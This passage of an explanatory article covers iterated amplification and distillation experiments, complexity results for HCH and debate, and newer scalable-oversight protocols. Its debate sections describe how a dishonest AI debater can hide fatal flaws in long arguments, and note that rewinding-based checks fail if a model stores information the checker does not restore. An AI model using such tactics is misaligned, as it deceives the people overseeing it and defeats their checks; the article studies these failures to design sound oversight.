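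4. X trains on the questions and answers that H′ produces.

H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task from an expert.

The loop can also pass on mistakes. In the parcel example, H needs two correct answers from X, so if X is right 95% of the time, independently, H is right about 90% of the time. Suppose X also has a 0.1% chance of learning each answer wrongly. After d doublings, its accuracy is 0.999 raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1, which is 97% for 32 to 63 passes (d = 5) but only 60% for 512 to 1,023 passes (d = 9). Running the whole tree with the same error rate at each question would give the same accuracy, so distillation saves calls but doesn't by itself reduce errors. To reduce them, X has to learn the general pattern well enough to correct some of the wrong answers it trains on.

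### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks, with a hand-coded program in place of the human overseer. The last column shows how many times the program was called during training.

| Task | Typical question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Who has the parcel after up to 63 passes? | Follow half the passes, then the other half | 7,000 |
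| Chained assignments | What is x, if x = f(y, z) and other lines define y and z? | Find y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What is the total value of all codes that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first \*, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links lead from s to t? | Find the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Root finding | Which label belongs to the group that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

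The instances started at size 8, which for the parcel task means eight people, and grew to size 64. The size went up by one whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

For comparison, the researchers trained similar models on the true answers, which took tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification came close to the same final accuracy, with at worst a modest slowdown, using only thousands or tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question. This saved the expert's time but not computation, because X still had to train on a very large number of answers, and producing them roughly doubled the computation per question.

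Christiano and colleagues remark that running the decompositions directly "is not efficient for any of the tasks". In the parcel task, splitting 63 passes all the way down takes 63 lookups, the same number as following the parcel one pass at a time. In the shortest-path task, the program has to find the first stop on the way from x to y, and it sends X that same question. It then compares X's answer with another candidate, which may be a random neighbour of x, and keeps the one that seems better. Run directly, this recursion would never end, because the question is one of its own subquestions. It works in training because X always gives some answer, and the comparison tends to improve on it.

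The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from its own combined answers without the process collapsing, even when nobody could run the full tree. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves open "whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also chose the training questions so that the necessary subquestions would come up often, which would be much harder to do for a question about transport policy. Evans and colleagues add that each task had its own model and that each question split into smaller questions of much the same kind. A transport question instead splits into questions of different kinds, such as ones about tunnels, timetables and interest rates.

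### The shortest tour of 20 cities

Fast algorithms exist for all five of these tasks, but the travelling salesperson problem is harder. A tour of 20 cities can take 19!/2 different routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need almost two years to check them all.

A recursion known as the Held–Karp algorithm does much better. Suppose that you start at home and want the shortest route through Paris, Rome and Oslo that ends in Oslo. You must arrive in Oslo from either Paris or Rome, so you need only two subquestions. What is the shortest route through both cities that ends in Paris, and what is the shortest that ends in Rome? Add the last leg to each answer and choose the smaller total. In general, if L(S, c) is the length of the shortest route from home through every city in the set S, ending at c, then

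L(S, c) = min over b of [L(S without c, b) + distance from b to c]

where b is any city in S other than c. When S contains only c, the answer is the distance from home. To find the whole tour, you try each of the 19 other cities as the last stop and add the distance home.

The same subquestions keep coming up. Here is part of the tree for a tour from home through four cities, A, B, C and D:

- The last stop is D
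  - The stop before D is C
    - Shortest route through A and B, ending at A
    - Shortest route through A and B, ending at B
- The last stop is C
  - The stop before C is D
    - Shortest route through A and B, ending at A
    - Shortest route through A and B, ending at B

The bottom two questions are the same in both branches, so a helper who wrote down the answers would have to work them out only once. With 20 cities, the repetition is enormous:

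| Cities in the set S | Questions in the full tree | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 17 | 5,814 | 2,907 |
| 10 | 335,221,286,400 | 923,780 |
| 1 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 19 |

There are 4,980,736 distinct questions across all set sizes, and answering them takes about 45 million additions, which a computer can do in about a second. The number of distinct questions for n cities is (n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻², which still grows exponentially, on the order of n·2ⁿ. For 40 cities, the computer would have to store about 11 trillion answers.

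Distillation would replace the stored answers with a neural network. Christiano and colleagues describe related methods similarly, as dynamic programming with neural networks in place of lookup tables. Training would begin with sets of two cities and move up one city at a time. At each stage the overseer would ask the network at most 19 subquestions, add a distance to each answer and pick the smallest total. Training would not require running the full tree or answering every distinct question.

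The network's task would be much harder than the table's, because a table holds the answers for only one map, while the network would have to compute any entry for a new map from the 190 distances between its cities. If P and NP differ in the way most computer scientists expect, no network whose size grows polynomially with the number of cities can do this exactly for every map.

The network might still come close to the shortest route, but small errors could compound. Suppose each stage of training can make the network's routes up to 0.5% longer. After the 19 stages for a 20-city tour, the route could be up to 10% too long, and after the 99 stages for 100 cities, up to 64%. The network should also return the route itself, not just its length, so that a program can measure the route and catch errors. If the overseer had only the lengths, it would tend to pick whichever one the network had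 underestimated most.

People don't use this recursion to find tours. They seem to rely on the outline of the dots or on clusters. An overseer could learn it in a few minutes, since each step involves only addition and comparison, but a model trained to imitate people drawing tours would have no chance to discover the recursion.

A more practical way to split a tour is to improve it piece by piece. *Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes a network that rebuilds stretches of at most 1,000 cities within a longer tour and then trains on the results, with 100 rounds of rebuilding in each training cycle. The experiments covered tours of 1,000 to 100,000 cities, far more than the recursion over sets can handle. This kind of split can't guarantee the shortest tour, because the overall order may be poor even when every stretch is as short as possible.

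### How much of a tree fits into one call

The tour recursion is one of the inefficient decompositions that Evans and colleagues say a distilled network might beat. The network's real competition, though, is LKH3, a conventional program that supplied the reference tours for the experiments with up to 100,000 cities.

Evans and colleagues also raise the objection that their proposal relies on distilling an exponential tree of calls into a single call, which is not possible in general. A network does a fixed amount of work per call, and some trees contain no shortcut for it to learn. They suggest using the distilled model where it is reliable and the slower amplified system elsewhere. This requires a way to tell which of the distilled model's answers are reliable.

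The main precedent for this training method is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero uses a network to guide a search through possible moves, trains the network to predict the search's results, and then searches again with the improved network. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead, yet the trained network plays well by human standards even without searching. AlphaZero is still much stronger when it searches.

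AlphaZero also has rules that determine who won, which a transport planner would lack, so mistakes in the network's judgment eventually show up as losses. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how the overseer splits questions and combines answers. If the overseer consistently ignores maintenance costs, the model learns to ignore them too, and nothing in the training corrects the omission.

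Even when a short computation exists, a network may not learn it. Evans and colleagues warned in 2019 that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one call, even from correct answers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that the standard way of training transformers, the networks behind language models, also fails on multi-digit multiplication. Many digits of the product depend on digits that are far apart in the question, and the network doesn't learn to connect them. A transformer did learn to multiply through implicit chain-of-thought, a training method that starts with written working and gradually removes it. So if X fails to learn a task from question-and-answer pairs, it may still be possible to distil the task, but X may need to see some of the working first.

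### Training on slightly larger instances without splitting them

A model can sometimes learn to solve larger instances without decomposing them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on correct answers to small problems. They then had each model answer problems one size larger, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this.

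| Task | Largest size with correct answers supplied | Size reached | Filter on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 10 digits | 120 digits | None |
| Addition, digits in reverse order | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written working | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and agreement |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | 30 steps | Agreement |

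Training a model on answers assembled from smaller instances works only if the model already gets most problems right when they are slightly larger than those it has trained on. Addition is easier with the digits written in reverse order, because the carry then moves in the direction of writing and each new digit depends on only a few others. A model that learned to multiply without writing out the steps couldn't extend this to larger numbers at all, so its own answers were useless for training.

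Mistakes can build up quickly over successive rounds, because wrong answers at one size make the model worse at the next. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. After seven rounds without a filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit multiplication was only 13.7%.

Simple filters prevented this without using the correct answers. Models often left out digits or steps, so one filter removed answers that were much shorter than the longest in their batch. Another kept an answer only if at least four of five separately trained models agreed on it. At one stage of multiplication, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed this filter were correct. In the mazes, agreement among three models worked about as well as a verifier that checked every step. Agreement doesn't reveal mistakes that the models share, though, and models trained in the same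 way may well share some.

Lee and colleagues also added errors to see how many a model could tolerate. Realistic errors, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers of the right length. Models tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five, but they didn't unlearn individual mistakes. Their accuracy on problems they had once got wrong fell further over later rounds, probably because the wrong answers stayed in the training data. In the 2018 experiment, X trained on each answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so mistakes from early versions of X soon left the training data.

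### Building the training answers from parts

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of the idea behind iterated amplification. They had models answer small problems, combined the answers using a fixed rule, and then trained the models on the results to solve the larger problem in one call. In one task, a model learned to find its way through a single room on a grid and then trained on chains of up to 13 rooms. The rule joined the routes through the rooms with the moves along the corridors between them.

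Training a model on its own direct answers did not improve it in this task, because all those answers were wrong. The combined answers were 99.1% correct for the size added in the first round and 93.8% correct for the size added in the twelfth. The model had to be accurate on single rooms from the start. One that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms solved 80.9% of chains of two to 13 rooms after training, averaged over the lengths, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

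Shin and colleagues prove a simple bound on the share of wrong training answers, ρ:

ρ ≤ ε + ξ

Here ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ is the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when every part is right. If a problem has three parts, each wrong 2% of the time, and the rule fails on 5% of problems, at most 11% of the combined answers are wrong. They are more accurate than the model's direct answers to the large problems if more than 11% of the direct answers are wrong.

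A faulty rule for combining answers can ruin the training, as happened with addition. The rule splits both numbers into blocks, adds the blocks separately and writes the results side by side. For 1133 + 2244, it joins 33 and 77 to make 3377, which is correct. For 1160 + 2245, it joins 33 and 105 to make 33105 instead of 3405. The rule fails when there is a carry from one block to the next, as there is in most sums with longer numbers and more blocks. By the last round, more than 80% of the combined answers were wrong. Removing sums with these carries from the training data raised average accuracy on 8- to 23-digit numbers from 33.5% to 93.7%.

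The model trained on the filtered sums could also handle carries between blocks, although it had never seen a long sum with a carry where two blocks met. It seems to have applied what it learned from carries inside blocks to these new positions. In this case the distilled model was better than the procedure that produced its training answers. The table compares the two on several tasks. The "parts combined" column shows the accuracy when the starting model answers the parts of each test problem and the rule combines them, with no further training.

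| Test problems | Starting model, one call | Starting model, parts combined | Final model, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–13 rooms | 0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| 13 rooms | 0% | 76.5% | 47.0% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Pipelines of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |

The pipelines are short programs in which each command works on the output of the one before. Distillation lost some accuracy on rooms and pipelines, where the rule is always valid, most of all on the longest chains of rooms. If accuracy matters more than speed, it is better to keep splitting such problems when answering them.

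A model trained on combined answers can also fail on particular kinds of input. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of repeated symbols in a string. The rule for combining answers took the longer of the two halves' runs, so it could never return a longer run that crossed the middle. The model's average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 symbols was 97.6%, but it was close to zero when a run crossed the middle and was three symbols longer than any run in either half. More rounds wouldn't have helped, because no training answer contained a run that long.

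The results for addition seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose models reached 70 digits by training on their own direct answers. Shin and colleagues tried that approach with the same kind of length filter on models that could add eight-digit numbers, and the models gained only one digit in 16 rounds. When the same models trained on their combined answers instead, they reached 23 digits with at least 97% accuracy at every length. Shin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to how far each starting model can go beyond its training data, which is hard to predict. Combining answers from parts makes training less dependent on that ability, but someone has to know a valid way to split the problem, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it.

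### When a verifier is available

If a program can check the answers, a model can learn by trial and error, but only if it sometimes succeeds. Shin and colleagues tested this with chains of five operations on a string. A model that practised directly never found a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. Brief training on combined answers, only 77% of them correct, raised its accuracy to 11.5%, and practice then raised it to 19.2%. Amplification could similarly help with the search for 300 mutual friends, though someone would still have to find a useful way to split the search.

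Easier practice problems can serve the same purpose. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a model wrote simpler variants of difficult integrals, then variants of those, and practised on them while a program checked its answers numerically. The model produced about 5,000 variants from ten original problems, and its accuracy on 100 test integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When it practised only on the ten originals, its accuracy never passed 3% and then fell to zero. A larger model improved from 50% to 73% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a student competition.

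These variants aren't subquestions, because their answers don't combine into an answer to the original. They aren't always easier, either. One example starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and offers x²/(x⁴ + 1) as its first simplification. The original reduces to 1/(x² + 1), a standard textbook integral, while the variant takes considerably more work to integrate. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants turned out harder than intended. This does little harm, because a problem that the model can't solve earns no reward and has little effect on training. In iterated amplification, the model trains on a wrong answer unless a filter catches it.

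Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned to solve new problems. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a model on its own string-editing programs, keeping only those that passed an exact check. The trained model solved more problems than the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but in all four training runs it solved fewer when each had 64. Training had made correct answers more frequent without widening the range of problems the model could solve. Strozzi notes that after much longer reinforcement learning, other researchers' models solved problems that the originals had failed at every number of attempts tested. Training could have had either effect on the integrals. The untrained model solved only 2% of them with ten attempts each, but ten may be too few to show what it could do.

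A correct answer to a large instance is less likely to be luck. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each digit of a 100-digit sum right, independently, it gets the whole sum right about once in 38,000 attempts. Even with 64 attempts per sum, it would solve fewer than one in 500 sums. The models that learned reverse addition from their own answers got almost every sum of that length right on the first attempt.

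## What a tree of helpers can solve in principle

Running a full tree of helpers usually takes too many resources, but theorists have asked what it could solve with unlimited resources. Their answers show what a scheme's rules allow, leaving aside the limits of real people and computers.

Their proofs make three assumptions:

- The overseer, H, can carry out any procedure that takes a polynomial number of steps, without mistakes, but nothing longer.
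- The model is optimal, meaning that it answers every question exactly as H would with the model's help. This is HCH with a tireless procedure in place of the person.
- Nobody counts the calls, so the tree can be exponentially large.

### Splitting a route at its midpoint

In a sliding-block puzzle, the player slides blocks of different shapes around a crowded tray to get from one position to another. Unlike in sliding-tile puzzles, the number of moves required can grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Robert Hearn and Erik Demaine proved that a fast algorithm for deciding whether one position can lead to another would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

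Suppose that it takes 40 bits to describe a position. There are then at most 2⁴⁰ positions, about a trillion. The shortest route between two of them never visits the same position twice, so it has fewer than 2⁴⁰ moves. H has to decide whether position A can reach position B within 2ᵏ moves, where k is 40 to begin with:

1. If k is 0, H checks whether the two positions are the same or one move apart.
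2. Otherwise, H considers a midpoint M and asks two questions. Can A reach M within 2ᵏ⁻¹ moves? Can M reach B within 2ᵏ⁻¹ moves?
3. If both answers are yes for some M, H answers yes. Otherwise H answers no.

Each split halves the number of moves, so 40 splits lead from a trillion moves to one.

H can't try a trillion midpoints alone, but H can split this search too, by asking whether there is a suitable midpoint whose description starts with 0 and whether there is one whose description starts with 1. The helper who receives the first question asks about 00 and 01, and so on for all 40 bits. No helper does more than ask two short questions and combine the answers. Splitting the search adds 40 levels to each halving, so the tree has 40 × 41 = 1,640 levels and up to 2¹⁶⁴⁰ questions at the bottom, a number with 494 digits.

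A single clerk with unlimited time could work through the same tree one branch at a time, erasing each branch before starting the next. For each of the 40 halvings, the clerk must remember the start, the end, the current midpoint and which half is in progress, which takes about 600 bytes in total. The work takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so the puzzle is in PSPACE.

The same recursion handles every other problem in PSPACE. The contents of a program's memory serve as a position, and each step of the program is a move. A program with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so it either stops within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever. H can find the program's answer by halving the number of steps s times. Each state leads to only one next state, so H doesn't have to search for a midpoint. As in the task of following a parcel, H asks for the state after half the steps, then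 where that state leads.

### Following a single branch

An opponent can replace most of the tree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question while a person judges. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that A can reach B. She names a midpoint, and the other system, Bob, picks the half he thinks is impossible. Alice then names a midpoint for that half, and so on. After 40 rounds, only one move is left for the judge to check.

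If Alice is right, she can name a real midpoint every time. If she is wrong, any midpoint she names leaves at least one impossible half, and Bob picks that half. If Alice instead claims that B cannot be reached, Bob has to name the midpoints.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, with a judge who needs only polynomial time. Without a debate, a judge who checks proposed answers can solve only problems in NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of s elementary operations can answer a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion operations, that is fewer than 33 bits.

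This depends on Bob knowing which half is impossible, and working that out can be as hard as solving the puzzle. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Longer chains of questions

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same kind of analysis to amplification. In what Hubinger calls weak HCH, helpers exchange only ordinary text of polynomial length. The human, H, receives the state of a program's memory, carries out one step, and asks the model what the program will output from there. This reaches PSPACE without midpoints, but the chain needs one helper for each step the program runs.

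Hubinger soon strengthened the result to EXP. A program that runs for exponentially many steps may fill an exponential amount of memory, which no helper could write down. H instead asks about one small part of it at a time, such as which symbol lies five squares to the right of a Turing machine's head after a trillion steps. The answer depends only on a few squares one step earlier, so H asks about those. The tree is far too deep to work through with a small amount of memory, but every question is short, because the number one trillion takes only 13 digits to write.

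EXP is also the most this version can solve, provided that every chain of questions ends. Only exponentially many questions are short enough to ask, so a computer could fill in a table of all the answers in exponential time, much as the Held–Karp algorithm does for tours.

Strong HCH removes the limit on length by letting helpers pass pointers, which are references to texts of any size. Each helper reads only a little of the text. H stores a program's memory as a chain of entries that each point to the next, changes one entry, and passes the pointers on. The memory can then grow without limit, so strong HCH can simulate any program that eventually stops. It can therefore solve every decidable problem, meaning any problem that some algorithm always answers correctly. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the texts behind the pointers.

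Hubinger presents these results as lower bounds, since each proof gives one strategy for H and a better strategy might solve more problems. But H follows an existing program in every proof, so the proofs show that the tree can carry out a known method without showing that H could find a way to split a question such as which transport design is better.

### An objection to reasoning about optimal models

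A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice. If so, no machine can be one of the optimal models in the proofs, because those models would solve such problems. The existing safety arguments for amplification and debate are about optimal models, so they would not establish that the model from a real training run is safe.

One reply was that the proofs are only analogies, because complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve any 3SAT problem with fewer than ten constraints, even though 3SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. On this reading, the proofs illustrate how a scheme could turn a weak ability into a stronger one. They also serve as a basic check, like a proof that a learning algorithm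 would succeed under ideal conditions that never quite hold.

Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but saw this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum rather than as bad news for the schemes. So the replies defend the proofs as a guide to how a scheme works, but largely concede that the proofs don't make a trained model safe.

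Some of the proofs are better guides to practice than others. In one, two debaters narrow their disagreement down to one move, which is roughly what real debaters should do. In another, helpers pass around the state of a Turing machine, and hardly anyone expects real helpers to answer questions that way.

### What failure on a large puzzle can show

A real scheme has limited resources. If those resources grow only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, the people, models and training together amount to a polynomial-time algorithm. If P and PSPACE differ, no such algorithm solves every sliding-block puzzle, so any scheme with these limits must fail on some large puzzles, however well it splits questions. A failure is therefore evidence against a scheme only if another method could have solved the same puzzle with similar resources.

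This reasoning needs only a weak assumption. PSPACE contains NP, so if P and NP differ, P and PSPACE differ too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a much stronger assumption, and it turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists results that relied on it, including one that finding the largest group of mutual friends takes exponential time in the worst case. An experimenter can no longer use that result to explain why a scheme failed, but the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP.

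Mathematicians are getting closer to a proof that the classes differ. On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have regarded this problem as a "warmup" for P and NP since the late 1970s. OpenAI followed a day later with a result on matrix multiplication. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP. Neither result settles whether P and PSPACE differ.

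### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters also have limited resources, which creates a problem that proofs about perfect play don't reveal. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

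One simple example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims: that there are none in the lower half of the range of possible factors, and none in the upper half. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which.

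The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so halving the range down to a single number takes 1,024 rounds. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the false claim is about one in 10³⁰⁸. Alice wins on every other path because it ends at a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments without such a giveaway for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly does the following:

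1. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that it supports your answer.

After enough repetitions, either the answer is in fact right or the argument includes several false claims that the debater can treat as true.

An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't reject arguments just for having that form. Random checks don't help much, because if one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 steps finds it only 2% of the time. Checks work much better on an argument that could survive some mistakes. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, 20 checks expose a wrong conclusion about 88% of the time.

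Barnes and Christiano believe the problem may also limit iterated amplification. Suppose H asks, for each of many ranges, whether RSA-2048 has a factor in it. A model that can't find factors would do best to say no every time, since that is almost always right, and H would wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

If the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust their conclusions only for problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. This limit removes most of the advantage that perfect play seemed to offer.

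### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, prevents obfuscation by making Alice produce the full argument. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step, Bob checks them all and names one he thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. If a puzzle solution had a million moves, the person would look at only one. Bob's work is long but takes no special insight, because he can check each step himself.

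*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the honest side of a debate can win in polynomial time even if the dishonest side has unlimited time. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The result requires that the debaters can produce an argument of polynomial length that a person could have checked in full.

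That rules out many uses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version people can judge is too long to write. If the length of that version grows as the cube of the length of the system's reasoning, for example, 10,000 steps become a trillion.

People's judgments can also differ. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a supposed flaw. She estimates that three quarters of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if her estimate was close.

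This version also requires that small changes in judgment have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If the chance of a yes on each judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a yes to the whole question must change by less than K points. The number of judgments grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps. Even with K = 1, the protocol takes about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment.

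### Arguments that can survive mistakes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues return to splitting a question in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but change Bob's task. Alice makes the subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and they continue with that subclaim. She earns a reward if Bob's later estimates, or a human judgment at the end, show that she was right.

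Suppose Alice divides the search for factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of her ten claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't find the factor either, so she can't tell which of his estimates is badly wrong, and she earns little.

Bob can use the same estimates unfairly against an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Each of his estimates is off by only ten percentage points, but together they make the conclusion look doubtful. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10.

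The protocol gives two guarantees:

- An honest Alice can win if she has a stable way to split the question and can answer all the subquestions.
- An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable.

The protocol may therefore reject a correct answer that has no stable argument, but in principle it doesn't reward a wrong one. The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's effort also grows by a factor of 8 for each additional subclaim in a split, or about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few parts. A July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability that caused an error in the original proof.

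*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. In its protocol, Bob can object that Alice's argument depends too much on individual subclaims. If it does, she loses. If it doesn't, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose that a claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. A paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of these at least about 26% of the time, or once in about 3.9 attempts, so ρ is about 3.9. If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, it can be false even if she is wrong about just one of them, so ρ is 50.

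With d levels of splitting, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the judge needs to run roughly ρᵈ debates. The table gives ρᵈ for five levels that all use the same kind of split. The full tree would have 9.5 billion questions at the bottom in all three cases.

| When the claim is true | ρ | Debates needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice names 66 | 3.9 | 900 |
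| A majority of 99 papers support it, and Alice names 50 | 50 | 310 million |
| All 99 papers support it | 99 | 9.5 billion |

Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer than ρᵈ human judgments on such a tree. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that the protocol can consult human judgment only as a black box.

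The midpoint recursion is a bad case for these protocols. A route is valid only if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at every level, and a route of 2⁴⁰ moves would need about 2⁴⁰ debates, which is no better than checking every move. But the rules of a puzzle aren't a black box, and a program can check any solution short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that future protocols could use Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that depend on human judgment.

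### Checking a model that has no honest opponent

Debate relies on at least one of the two systems arguing for the right answer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption by rewinding the model, which can't be done with a person. The checker saves a snapshot of the model after it has worked out its answers, asks about one of them, and restores the snapshot before asking about the next. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adjust its next reply to fit the earlier one.

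The method works when the result of a computation would stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgments in it changed. If that fraction is 1%, the result can be wrong only if more than 1% of the model's claimed judgments are wrong, and 300 random checks would find at least one wrong judgment about 95% of the time. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because earlier proofs show that nobody can efficiently check arbitrary computations that rely on a black box.

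Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that called an image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker typically called it about 76 times. On the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long as doing the work directly, not counting the checker's one-time preparation. The guarantee no longer holds if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

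## Skills that resist division into short separate tasks

The proofs about what an unlimited tree can solve all give the overseer, H, a procedure to follow, but people have many skills for which nobody has a procedure. A translator can turn a French sentence into good English without being able to explain how, and a physicist may study for years before understanding a theory. A tree of helpers who each spend a few minutes, or a day, on one small piece of a question may lack such skills, however many helpers it has.

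### Reachability and obstructions

In 2016 Christiano proposed a way to state this concern precisely, in terms of policies. A policy determines what a system does with every possible input.

Suppose a policy A can't tell you whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds can ask A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then answer that sugar is about six times as soluble. The amplified policy, A⁺, gives whatever answers the person reaches with A's help before time runs out. Christiano suggests a time limit of one day for real use.

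The definitions are as follows:

- B ⪰ C means that we would be at least as happy with policy B as with policy C in any situation that might arise.
- C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if A can reach some intermediate policy that can reach C.
- An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never gives one at least as good as any policy in the upper group.

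If any policy can't be reached from the starting policy, there is an obstruction. The lower group contains the starting policy and every policy reachable from it, and the upper group contains the rest. Amplification can't turn a policy in the lower group into one in the upper group, because any policy it produced would be reachable and therefore already in the lower group.

The starting policy can be one that never answers. Amplifying it gives what a person can do alone in a day, and amplifying the result gives what a person can do in a day with helpers who each have that ability. You can therefore look for obstructions by asking what an organisation of unlimited size could never do if each member worked for only one day.

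### Missing information and missing understanding

Christiano's formal example is a person whose brain holds a random function. You read out a string of 0s and 1s, one digit per second, and the person replies with 0 or 1. No rule connects the strings to the replies, so the only way to learn a reply is to ask. A day has 86,400 seconds, so nobody can learn the reply to a string of 86,401 digits within a day, and a guess is right only half the time.

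The lower group contains every policy that uses f only on strings short enough to read out in a day. Amplifying one of these policies gives the person another day of questions, but each question still has to fit into that day, so the result stays in the lower group. Adding helpers or rounds doesn't change this. A longer time limit would allow longer strings, but their length would still be limited.

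Christiano's harder example is to write a very good textbook on general relativity using workers who each have one day and have never studied calculus. Even with a whole physics library, they would still be stuck, because there may be no series of lessons that could teach one of them general relativity in a day. They would have to explain the theory correctly without any of them understanding it.

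The random function task is obstructed by missing information, which is easy to prove. In the textbook task the obstacle is missing understanding, and nobody has proved that the task can't be done; Christiano only remarks that it seems hard.

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on factored cognition, gave a smaller example in 2018. Workers who get about 15 minutes each have to solve an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. They lack the concepts and habits that someone reading the book in order would have gained from dozens of easier exercises, so they would need a written substitute.

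### Skills that people can't put into words

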